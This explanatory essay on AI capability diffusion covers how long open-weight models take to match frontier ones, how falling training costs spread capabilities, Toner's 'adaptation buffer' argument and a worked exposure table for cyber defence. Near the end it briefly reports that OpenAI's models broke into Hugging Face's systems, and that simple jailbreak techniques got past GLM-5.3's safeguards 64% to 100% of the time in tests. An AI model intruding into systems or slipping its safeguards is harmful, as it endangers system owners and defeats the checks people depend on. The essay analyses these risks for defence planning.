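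The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, which included the 29 days since Moonshot had published the weights, because no better open model had appeared in that time. Researchers can measure the lag only for skills that an open model has already matched. In July, nobody could say how far behind Kimi K3 was on full ExploitBench attacks, only that it hadn't caught up.

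### Falling costs

Open equivalents keep appearing partly because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. f_h converts the money into a number of operations, and f_a converts the operations into the trained model's performance, p. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the price of a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the performance effect.

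Estimates suggest that the computing AI developers get for a dollar has doubled about every two years, and that the number of operations needed for a standard image-recognition task has halved every nine months. Suppose both rates apply to a model that costs $100 million to train. After three years, better methods would cut that cost by a factor of 16 and better chips by a further factor of 2.8, for a total of about 45. A newcomer could then train an equally capable model for about $2.2 million, while a leading developer still spending $100 million could train one that would have cost about $4.5 billion at the start.

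The leader therefore stays ahead while the older capability spreads. In the paper's example, a large developer reaches "Capability X" first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford to train a model that has it. The leader may lose its advantage if performance on the task has a ceiling. For example, once a program recognises nearly every handwritten digit, further progress hardly matters.

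On these figures, an individual might wait years to train such an AI model, far longer than the lags measured in 2026. The estimate is longer because the simple version of the model assumes that people use only what they train themselves. When a company publishes weights, individuals get the capability at once, so they wait only for the first company able and willing to publish. They may wait longer to run it at home. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, too many for a home computer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within about a year.

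### Using the delay to prepare

Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a harmful capability and its spread, during which governments and leading developers should prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" and argued that the main aim of misuse policy should be to use it well.

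Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She objects that the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, and that the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Governments would therefore have to watch ever more people and ever smaller computers. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the authorities have to monitor anybody with enough soil.

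She would use the buffer to help operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, to build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and to plan for recovery from a major attack. She suggests guarding against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She also supports better forecasts, so that people can start preparing sooner, and limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability.

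Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. A new technique might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Pilz and colleagues add that some capabilities may favour attackers however long defenders have to prepare. For example, an excellent program for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They want governments to identify such capabilities early and prepare ways to restrict them.

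### A worked example

Suppose a provider withdraws a hosted model today, and a group of attackers loses a hacking skill. The attackers saved nothing from the model, and no other hosted model will help them, but five months later a developer publishes an open model with the same skill. Defenders can stop the attacks by replacing some vulnerable software, but the replacement protects nobody until it is finished.

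If work starts s months from now and takes D months, the attackers can use the skill for

Months exposed = max(0, s + D − 5)

Without the withdrawal, they could use it from today, and the example assumes that defenders would then start at once.

| Time needed for the defence | Work starts | Exposed without withdrawal | Exposed with withdrawal | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Today | 3 months | 0 months | 3 months |
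| 9 months | Today | 9 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | In 5 months | 3 months | 3 months | 0 months |
| 9 months | In 5 months | 9 months | 9 months | 0 months |

The withdrawal prevents more exposure when the defence takes nine months, even though the defence is finished four months late. To finish in time, defenders would have to start four months before the withdrawal, which is why Toner values early forecasts. If they wait until the open model appears to start, the attacks come later but last just as long.

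If the lag is overestimated, defenders may not finish in time. If the open model arrives after two months instead of five, even defenders who start the three-month job today will be exposed for one month, and those who start the nine-month job today will be exposed for seven.

The example also assumes that the defenders can work as fast without the model as with it. That may be false if they also lose access in the withdrawal, as Mythos 5's trusted partners did in June 2026.

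### How defenders have used the time

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI put the programme's cost at more than $100 million. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and judge that the head start ended about five months after the announcement, when GLM-5.3 gave anyone similar abilities.

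The defenders clearly used the time, but the number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many are now harmless. Someone still has to write each fix, and users have to install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users as an update. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone still running the old version. So finding flaws faster helps only if updates also reach users faster.

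Z.ai created a much shorter buffer by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. That work seems to have achieved little, since simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its results call for some caution, but even good safeguards would have been hard to keep in place once people could retrain the weights.

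A July article in Lawfare calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Toner would agree about the long run, but securing those systems takes time, and restricting a model can provide some. Other critics of restrictions point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. That is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but OpenAI still controlled access to GPT-5.5, so its release doesn't show what would happen with an equivalent open model.

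Attackers may also need less time than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. But an open release also helps defenders, including those no provider had selected for early access. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July.
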